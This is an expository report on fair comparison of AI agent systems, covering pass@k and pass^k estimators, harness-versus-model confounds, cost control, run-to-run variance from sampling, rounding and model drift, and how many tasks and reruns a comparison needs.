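# Fair Comparison of AI Agent Systems: Variance, Held-Out Tasks, and Matched Tool-Call and Stage Budgets

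## What a comparison of agent systems measures

An AI agent system is a language model combined with software that runs commands for the model, feeds the results back to it and determines when the work is over. Researchers and companies compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check on the result, and publish the share of tasks each system solved. Buyers use these scores to choose products, and researchers use them to decide which designs are worth copying. The scores are easy to misread because each one depends on the tasks, the software around the model and how much computation the system could use, and all three often differ between two published scores.

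### The agent loop

In one sample task from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent has to fix login code that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows on such tasks. The software assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, facts about the working folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to print one of the authentication files. The software carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now contains the faulty code, so the next response may be an edit, and the one after that a test run. If a test fails, the software adds the error text to the prompt too. The cycle ends when the model returns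 a message without a tool call.

A grader then checks the agent's work. In Anthropic's example, it runs tests with an empty password and a missing one, and the repaired code has to reject both. The agent's statement in its final message that it succeeded does not count.

A harness, which some writers call a scaffold or an agent framework, is the software around the model. It consists of the prompts, tools, context management, retries and stopping rules. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on clinical tasks, formally defines a harness as three procedures that run in a loop. The first builds the model's input text from the current state (history, files, remaining budget). The second executes the model's response and updates the state. The third is a stopping rule that checks the state before each new cycle. In this definition, the model is only a probability distribution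 over responses to its input text, and an agent is the pair of model and harness. In this report, an agent system is one model in one harness with fixed settings. A step is one model call in the main loop, with any tool use it triggers. A stage is a named phase of a harness, such as planning, execution or checking, and may contain many steps.

### Trials, runs and pass rates

A trial is one attempt by an agent system at one task. A run is one pass through the whole task set with one trial per task, and the pass rate is the share of tasks solved in that run. Because models sample their output at random, a rerun (another run with nothing changed) usually gives a slightly different pass rate. In typical coding tests, the difference is a few percentage points. A flip is a task that passes in one run and fails in another. Pass@1 is the expected pass rate over all possible runs.

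Two further measures describe what happens over several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k do. Suppose that there are N tasks, that each has m recorded trials, and that task i succeeded in cᵢ of them. The standard estimates are then

pass@k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k) ]

pass^k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k) ]

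where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero when b exceeds a. The formulas count subsets. With ten trials of a task, six of them successful, there are 120 ways to pick three trials; 4 of these contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. So the task contributes 116/120, or 97%, to pass@3 and 20/120, or 17%, to pass^3. At k = 1 both formulas reduce to the average pass rate over the m runs.

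The pass@k estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who also released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. They warned that putting the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. This formula gives 94% in the example, and its estimates are too low on average because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. For the same reason, p^k is too high on average as an estimate of pass^k.

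Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, because customer service requires consistency. A programmer who can test ten candidate solutions needs only one that works, but an airline wants its booking agent to get the same request right every time. The best system they tested, built on GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Using pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption with Codex-S, a 2021 code model, which solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample each. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the grading tests to choose a sample, but 44.5% when they chose the sample with the highest average token probability.

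An agent's overall pass rate does not determine its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or its pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so passes three in a row about 42% of the time. That calculation holds for a single task or for tasks of equal difficulty. An agent that always solves half the tasks and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the others also has a pass@1 of 75%, but its pass^3 is 56%. Tasks in real benchmarks also vary in difficulty. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. The agent's pass@1 was 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had carried the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5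 about 0.5%.

### The quantity to estimate

A budget is the most of some resource that a system may use on a task: calls, steps, time, money, or tokens, the fragments of text in which providers meter and bill a model's work. Write A(x, b) for the probability that system A solves task x within budget b, and B(x, b) for the same probability for system B. A comparison tries to estimate

D = the average of A(x, b) − B(x, b) over all tasks x in a stated population

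which is the difference between the two systems' expected pass rates. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample from that population, or at least the researchers treat them as one. In a paired comparison they run both systems on the same tasks and average the differences task by task, so that a lucky draw of easy tasks helps both sides.

Results on SWE-bench Verified can support a claim about issues in popular Python projects, but they are weaker evidence for a claim about programming in general. The sample of tasks also stops being representative if the designers tuned a system on it, so careful studies separate development tasks, used to design, tune or choose a system, from held-out tasks, which nobody touches until the final measurement. The budget is only a ceiling. The realised cost, meaning what a system actually used, may be far below it, and the ceiling matters only when it is a binding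 limit, meaning that it ends trials or changes their outcome.

An invented example shows how much the result of a comparison depends on these conditions. Harness A edits the code immediately. Harness B adds a planning stage and a checking stage, which use calls and help mainly on long tasks. The task population contains short fixes and long changes, and the success probabilities, in per cent, are as follows.

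| Model and budget | Task mix | Short fixes, A / B | Long changes, A / B | Pass@1, A / B | D (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, 60 calls | half short, half long | 80 / 75 | 30 / 50 | 55 / 62.5 | −7.5 |
| Model 1, 60 calls | nine-tenths short | 80 / 75 | 30 / 50 | 75 / 72.5 | +2.5 |
| Model 1, 20 calls | half short, half long | 75 / 65 | 25 / 10 | 50 / 37.5 | +12.5 |
| Model 2, 60 calls | half short, half long | 70 / 55 | 25 / 30 | 47.5 / 42.5 | +5 |

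Harness B leads in the top row. Each of the other rows changes one condition, and harness A leads in all of them, although both harnesses stay the same. The table gives true probabilities, so noise does not explain the reversal. A claim that A beats B is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, the budget and the model.

### Which model, which harness, which product

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that readers treat the same benchmark score as a property of the model when they compare papers, of the benchmark when they track progress, and of the agent when they decide what to deploy. It argues that only the deployment reading is well defined, given how researchers now report scores.

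Finding out which model is better requires running them all in the same harness. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL. Such a ranking holds only for that harness, because any harness includes design choices that suit some models more than others.

To compare harnesses, one keeps the model fixed and changes the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, a gap about twice as wide as the spread among the six models. Zhang and colleagues took these figures from a public leaderboard, not a matched experiment, so some of the gap may come from unequal budgets. Wang and colleagues list what a controlled comparison of harnesses should hold constant: the tasks and their environments, the exact version of the model and the way it is served, the context window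 (the most text the model can take in at once), the deadline and the set of random seeds. The prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules may differ, because they are part of the harness being tested. Under those controls, Wang and colleagues found no harness that was best across models and tasks, so a claim that one harness is better also needs to name the model.

A buyer gets a model and a harness together and wants to know which package does more for the money. A comparison for this purpose can fairly let everything differ, as long as nobody credits the gap to the model or the harness alone. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep this question separate from questions about the model or the harness alone. It crosses four general-purpose harnesses with several models, and uses two fixed pairings, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and DeepSeek V4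 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness, only as reference points.

A comparison of agent systems can accidentally mix the effect of the model with the effect of the harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares models on SWE-bench Verified within one small harness, mini-SWE-agent, where the score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. The survey then attributes the difference between 73.2% in SWE-agent and 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent to the choice of harness, but the first score is from Claude Opus 4 and the second is from Opus 4.5. The 3.6-point difference therefore reflects both a new harness and a newer model, and the two scores alone cannot separate their effects.

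### The HumanEval result

Much of the present concern with fair comparison goes back to July 2024, when Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, re-examined three well-known agents on HumanEval. All three write a solution, run it on the example tests in the problem statement and react to failures. LDB debugs the code, LATS searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model comment on its mistake before it tries again. The group at Princeton set them against the bare model and three baselines with almost no design in them:

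- Retry calls the same model again, up to five times, whenever the solution fails an example test.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves up through GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B to GPT-4 after each failure.

Each system ran five times on all 164 problems. The table gives each system's mean, lowest and highest accuracy, and the mean cost of a full run.

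| System | Accuracy, % (range) | Cost, US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2 (92.1–93.9) | 2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0 (91.4–92.7) | 2.51 |
| GPT-4, single call | 89.6 (87.8–90.9) | 1.93 |
| Escalation | 85.0 (84.1–85.4) | 0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3 (92.1–94.5) | 6.36 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0 (89.0–92.1) | 2.19 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0 (82.3–91.5) | 134.50 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8 (86.0–90.9) | 3.90 |

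Warming matched the best agent at well under half the cost. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored lower than both warming and a single call to GPT-4. The mixed version of LDB was an exception because it cost slightly less than warming, though it scored about two points lower. Each problem is worth 0.6 points, so the small score gaps near the top of the table mean little, and the case against the complex agents depends on their cost.

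It is less clear how far this result generalizes. HumanEval problems are short and come with example tests that a retrying program can use to decide when to stop. On tasks without such a check, the obvious simple substitute is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer among independent samples from one model, but this works only when separate samples can give the same answer. Kapoor and colleagues allowed that planning and reflection might help on harder work such as SWE-bench. The 2025 journal version of *AI Agents That Matter* softened the point further. It kept the same accuracies and costs, but changed a heading about "lack of evidence" for such techniques to one about "lack of clarity". It also added that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o using retries and reflection, even after accounting for computation. That result compares models, so it doesn't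 show whether a planning or reflection stage in the harness is worth its cost.

The paper's recommendation remained that agent evaluations must control for cost, even when nobody cares about the money. Retrying raises accuracy without any new idea, so accuracy alone cannot show that a design is an advance. The paper also proposed rules for held-out tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) followed it with shared infrastructure for running agent evaluations.

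The right unit of cost depends on the question. For a scientific comparison of models, Kapoor and colleagues accept measures of computation, since prices change and large providers have economies of scale. A buyer needs the cost in dollars, and Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to publish token counts as well so that anyone can recalculate it at current prices. The calculation also has to reflect how people will use the system. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives the model all the questions about a book at once. Measured that way, a system that retrieves relevant passages cost half as much as one that reads the whole novel. When users ask their questions one at a time, the second system has to process the whole novel for each question, and retrieval was more than 20 times cheaper at roughly equal accuracy.

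## Why the same agent scores differently on a rerun

An agent's pass rate can change on a rerun for four reasons. The model's output is sampled randomly. The servers that run the model round numbers differently from one request to the next. Tools and websites return different results at different times. Companies that host models sometimes change them without changing the name. An evaluator can often turn off random sampling with a single setting, but the other causes remain.

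### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature. The software draws the next token from this distribution. Lowering T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

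Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that an evaluator can in principle repeat a sampled output exactly. Sampling uses a pseudo-random number generator, so the same seed gives the same text if the model, input and arithmetic are also the same. An agent rarely meets those conditions for long, because its input soon includes tool results, which can differ between runs even with the same seed, for example when a web page changes or a request times out.

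### Rounding errors at temperature 0

Many researchers set the temperature to 0 to make their results repeatable, but the output still varies. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0 because the first addition rounds the 0.1 away, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Token scores come from long sums, and adding the terms in a different order changes the scores' last digits.

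A small change in token probabilities can change which token greedy decoding picks when two are nearly tied for first place. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model assigned 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" in one run. In another run on the same question, it assigned 46.65% to "have" and 46.64% to "know", so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

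*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order of additions changes between identical requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch and divides the sums among processor cores according to the batch's size. The order of additions for a given request therefore depends on how busy the server is. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

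Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the processor. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave bit-for-bit identical results. When the lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation that the order changes with batch size, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same account.

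The fix mainly helps people who run a model on their own machines, and it slows the model down. The lab's test workload took 42 seconds with it instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used serving program.

Yuan and colleagues tested four small models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to 0 on AIME and 0.12 points on MATH500.

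Agents make many model calls per task, so small differences between runs have more chances to change the result. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, unintentionally measured how often results change on a rerun. Its simulated user comments only after an agent's first attempt has failed, so first attempts with and without the simulated user are reruns of the same setup. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between passing and failing across two such runs with the coding model M2.7, as did 104 of 820 (12.7%) with GLM-5. On one project, GLM-5's pass rate fell from 60% to 25%. These agents also ran real software, so rounding may not explain every change.

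### Tools and environments

An agent can issue the same command twice and get different results. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, web pages, files, clocks and users' replies among the causes. The harness adds more variation when a timeout or a failed format check triggers a retry. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues tested web-search agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) and counted every query that exceeded 120 seconds as a wrong answer. Under such a rule, a slow website can turn a success into a failure. The grader can also add variation if it matches answers loosely or uses another language model as a judge.

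Evaluators can reduce this variation by running agents on snapshots of websites and databases or by replaying recorded tool results. Replaying helps only while the agent makes the same calls as in the recorded run.

An agent's scores can vary widely between runs even when the environment is nearly constant. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The agents worked in isolated containers with the same data and no network access except to the model. The score was the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Retraining an agent's finished program from scratch changed its AUC by at most about 0.0002 in the cases checked. Repeating the agent's whole attempt gave a standard deviation of about 0.011, roughly fifty times as large.

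### Drift in hosted models

Reruns days or weeks apart may not use the same model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted endpoints every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the probabilities of the top candidates. Individual values fluctuate because of rounding, so they tested whether the averages had shifted. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The test detects any lasting difference, including new hardware or serving software, so a detected change does not mean the provider altered the model's weights or that benchmark scores changed.

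Some changes to a hosted model lower its quality. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September 2025, and another affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic identified three bugs in a later postmortem, in infrastructure, routing and compilation. A company can also update its harness. InfoQ (2026), covering a later postmortem on Claude Code, quotes a user who found it deceptive to publish benchmarks with one system prompt and then change it.

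Customers have few ways to notice such drift. Some tests can detect whether a provider has swapped one model for another, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that these tests work by averaging out variation within a single model. Evaluators need to see that variation when a model's configuration changes but its name stays the same.

Drift can bias a comparison if one system's trials all run before the other's. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names but could not control which build the host served. They also compared a larger model with the previous day's runs of a smaller one, so an overnight change could have affected the result. Alternating the two systems' trials exposes both to roughly the same changes.

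### Sixty thousand trials on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect of these causes on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for agentic coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote, and in R2E-Gym, the harness in which DeepSWE-preview was trained. They tried each pairing at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations gave 60,000 trials. The table shows eight of the combinations.

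| Model | Harness | Temperature | Mean pass rate, % | Standard deviation, points | Lowest and highest run, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4–26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8–25.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8–32.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 18.2–21.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 31.6–37.0 |
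| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 17.0–21.6 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 61.8–65.0 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 32.2–37.0 |

Across all 12 combinations, the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that level, two single runs of an unchanged system differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 points or more about one time in six. So a developer who edits a prompt, runs the benchmark once and gains 2 points has little evidence that the edit helped. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a true 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each version.

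Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. The standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of the six pairings and the same in the other two. This is only weak evidence that temperature 0 increases the spread, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature 0 can also hurt accuracy. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent, far more than noise could explain, while Devstral-2 scored 63.8% in the same harness, almost unchanged. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to make scores repeatable may therefore get lower scores that still vary between runs.

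A fairly stable total score can hide many tasks whose results flip between runs, because newly solved tasks offset newly failed ones. Suppose a system solves task i with probability pᵢ and the N tasks vary independently. Then the variance of the pass rate is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N², and the chance that task i flips between two runs is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The expected share of tasks that flip is therefore 2N times the variance. For 500 tasks and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, that is about 22%. *AgentLens* (2026) reports the same pattern in five runs of a coding agent built on GLM-5.1. The agent's overall quality index had a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.94, but of 32 test scenarios, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results.

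### From one token to a different outcome

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared the full text of the trials, including tool results, to find where reruns first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at the recommended temperature and token 32 at temperature 0. These positions are typically within the first 1% of a trial. Each token depends on the text before it, so a different word can lead to a different tool call, and a different result becomes part of the model's next input.

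One example is a task from Django, a Python web framework, that asks for a new iteration method in a class named Paginator. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. From token 94, one run planned to search for the Paginator class, while the other planned to check the Django source code. The first tool call then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The run that searched a single file had the right file, but it inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the Python syntax and failed. The broader search led the other run to examine the code more closely and produce a correct fix.

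The example shows how a small difference can grow, but it doesn't prove that token 94 decided the outcome. Both runs found the right file, and the fatal error came later, after many more points where the runs could have diverged. A direct test would be to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the pass rates. Most early differences seem harmless, since reruns diverge almost immediately but most tasks still end the same way.

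Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks get longer, because differences have more time to accumulate. Later evidence is mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated trials on GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on research questions at three levels of difficulty. Some models became less consistent on harder questions, while others became more consistent. One likely reason for the increase is that an agent that fails a question every time counts as perfectly consistent.

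### How retries gain from variation

Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the chance that five attempts at a task include both successes and failures. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, that is 52.9% minus 15.5%, or 37.4%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0.2, it is 76.2% minus 49.1%, or 27.1%.

A harness that retries can turn this disagreement into a higher score. DeepSWE-preview solves 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average, but not always the same ones, so five attempts and a perfect check on the results would raise its score by 18.5 points. The largest such gain in the study was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. Of two models with the same pass@1, the one whose results vary more gains more from retries, so a comparison between a harness that retries and one that doesn't partly measures how variable the model is.

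These gains are upper limits, because real harnesses rarely have a perfect check. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested a realistic check. After rejecting any attempt that broke the task's data rules, they selected the best of three on data the agents could also use, then scored the chosen program on a million unseen flights. The median AUC was 0.0081 higher than for a single attempt, about three-quarters of a typical run-to-run standard deviation.

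### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose summarising consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a statistic from psychology and medicine. It divides the variation in results into differences between tasks and differences between trials of the same task:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the tasks' average scores, and σ_w² is the variance among trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. An ICC of 1 means that each task gives the same result on every trial. An ICC near 0 means that the tasks all have about the same chance of success, so knowing which task was run barely helps predict a trial's result.

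The researchers ran 64 trials on each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, using GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search. The last column of the table converts their variances into the chance that two attempts at the same question score differently. That chance is 2σ_w² when every answer is either right or wrong.

| GAIA level | Accuracy, %, GPT-4o / GPT-5 | ICC, GPT-4o / GPT-5 | Chance that two attempts disagree, %, GPT-4o / GPT-5 |
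|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 22.7 / 62.3 | 0.561 / 0.774 | 16 / 11 |
| 2 | 23.2 / 54.2 | 0.662 / 0.745 | 12 / 13 |
| 3 (hardest) | 6.6 / 44.2 | 0.304 / 0.629 | 9 / 19 |

On Level 3, GPT-5's attempts disagreed about twice as often as GPT-4o's (last column), although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from these results that GPT-5 is both more accurate and more consistent. GPT-5 had the higher ICC because it solved some questions reliably and failed others, which increased the variance between questions. GPT-4o failed almost every question, so its scores hardly differed between questions, and even a little variation between trials produced a low ICC. The ICC therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks as well as on the agent, which makes it a poor measure for comparing agents with very different accuracy.

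The sample from FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents, had 50 questions. GPT-5 with search was the most accurate of the eight systems at 77.3% but had the lowest ICC, 0.496. GPT-4o with search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.735. Here the disagreement rate also shows that GPT-5 was less consistent, since two of its attempts disagreed about 18% of the time, compared with about 13% for GPT-4o.

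The ICC also does not separate variation caused by the model's sampling from variation caused by slow websites, timeouts or an inconsistent grader. The researchers did not check how consistently their grader, another language model, marked the same answer. Their formula overestimates the ICC when there are few trials, because the task averages then contain some trial-to-trial noise. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two trials to 0.304 with 64. A high ICC does not show that one agent is better than another, which requires comparing their pass rates.

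A low standard deviation across runs can be misleading. *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can improve software qualities other than functionality, ran each system five times. GPT-4.1 in a small harness had no variation because it scored zero every time.

### Evidence from newer models

Bjarnason and colleagues tested only three open-weight models, on tasks from one coding benchmark, with two harnesses that both keep the whole conversation in the model's input. Many commercial harnesses instead use compaction, which means they summarise or delete older text when the input gets too long. A summary may leave out a detail in one run and keep it in the next, so compaction could add variation of its own.

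Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five trials per task on GAIA and on 26 tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. For each task they computed (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful trials, and averaged the results. The measure is 1 when all trials of a task agree and close to 0 when they split about evenly. Scores were low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A task that a model always fails also scores 1, so some of the smaller models' advantage may come from tasks they never solve.

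*EvoWeb* (2026) reran the full evaluation three times for models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 32 web applications. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The 0.001 gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on the main leaderboard is therefore too small to rank them. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Compaction was on in every run, so these figures do not isolate its effect.

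Scores on longer scientific tasks can vary even more. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on Qwen3.5 models to find and operate specialist models in astronomy and genomics. They tried 432 combinations of settings on each of four tasks, with five runs of each. In 42% of cases, the agent submitted an answer in some runs but not in others. This share ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task, and some of the inconsistency reflects deadlines of 5 to 20 minutes. They also computed an ICC, but across combinations of settings instead of tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between settings explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and the other 53.9% came from differences between runs with the same settings.

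Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six agent-model pairings 52 times each on the flight-delay task. Scores within a pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. These results come from a single task, so the noise can't average out across tasks, but a team that tries two agents on its own project is in much the same position.

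## How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

A benchmark score can differ from a system's true pass rate because the system had a lucky run or because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit it. Extra runs reduce only the first error, and reducing the second requires more tasks. A claim about just the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified is subject to the first error, but a claim about Python issues in general is subject to both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these errors prediction noise and data noise, and argues that most evaluations must count both because people care more about the underlying ability than about the specific questions.

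### Luck in the runs and luck in the tasks

Suppose that an evaluator draws N tasks at random from a large population and runs m independent trials of each. If pᵢ is again the system's chance of solving task i, one trial has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the average of m trials has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m. The probabilities pᵢ also differ from task to task. By the law of total variance these two variances add, and averaging over N independent tasks divides the sum by N:

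Var(mean pass rate) = Var(p) / N + E[p(1 − p)] / (N·m)

Var(p) is the variance of the success probability across tasks, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single trial. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one. The number of trials m appears only in the second term.

DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in the harness its developers used to train it, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. All runs used the same 500 tasks, so only the second term contributed to that deviation. Setting E[p(1 − p)]/500 equal to 0.015² gives an average trial variance of 0.1125. A single trial of a randomly drawn task has a total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.2257, which leaves 0.1132 for Var(p). The standard errors follow from these two components.

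| Runs | Standard error for the same 500 tasks, points | Standard error for new tasks of the same kind, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.5 |

Ten runs use 5,000 trials. Running 5,000 different tasks once each would cost about the same to run and give a standard error of 0.7 points. But somebody has to write and check those tasks, so evaluators can often improve the estimate only by rerunning the tasks they already have.

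Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same decomposition to decide how many reruns are worthwhile. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each task twice instead of once removes a third of the variance, running it four times removes half, and no number of runs removes more than two-thirds. For DeepSWE-preview the limit is about half. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that comparing configurations of their science agents takes about five runs each, but they had only four tasks, and rerunning those gives little information about performance on other tasks.

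Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. For example, a model might answer a set of true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right every time. This removes the randomness between runs but triples Var(p) from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run, the total variance is unchanged. With many runs, it is higher than before, because reruns cannot reduce Var(p).

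### Two systems on the same tasks

The same reasoning applies to D, the difference between two systems' expected pass rates. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be their success probabilities on task i, and let dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. If both systems run m trials on the same N tasks, the variance of the estimated difference is

Var(estimate of D) = Var(d) / N + ( E[a(1 − a)] + E[b(1 − b)] ) / (N·m)

where Var(d) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2·Cov(a, b).

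If each system ran on separate tasks, the covariance term would be zero. The same tasks are usually hard for both systems, so the covariance is positive and pairing reduces the variance without extra runs. Miller brought this standard method to language-model evaluation and recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two systems' scores.

Var(d) measures the system-by-task interaction, meaning how much one system's advantage changes from task to task. If system A were exactly 2 points better on every task, Var(d) would be zero and enough reruns would measure the gap to any precision we wanted. In practice, each system is better at some tasks and worse at others, so the sample may contain too many tasks that favour A. Rerunning those tasks gives a more precise estimate of the gap on that sample but doesn't correct the imbalance.

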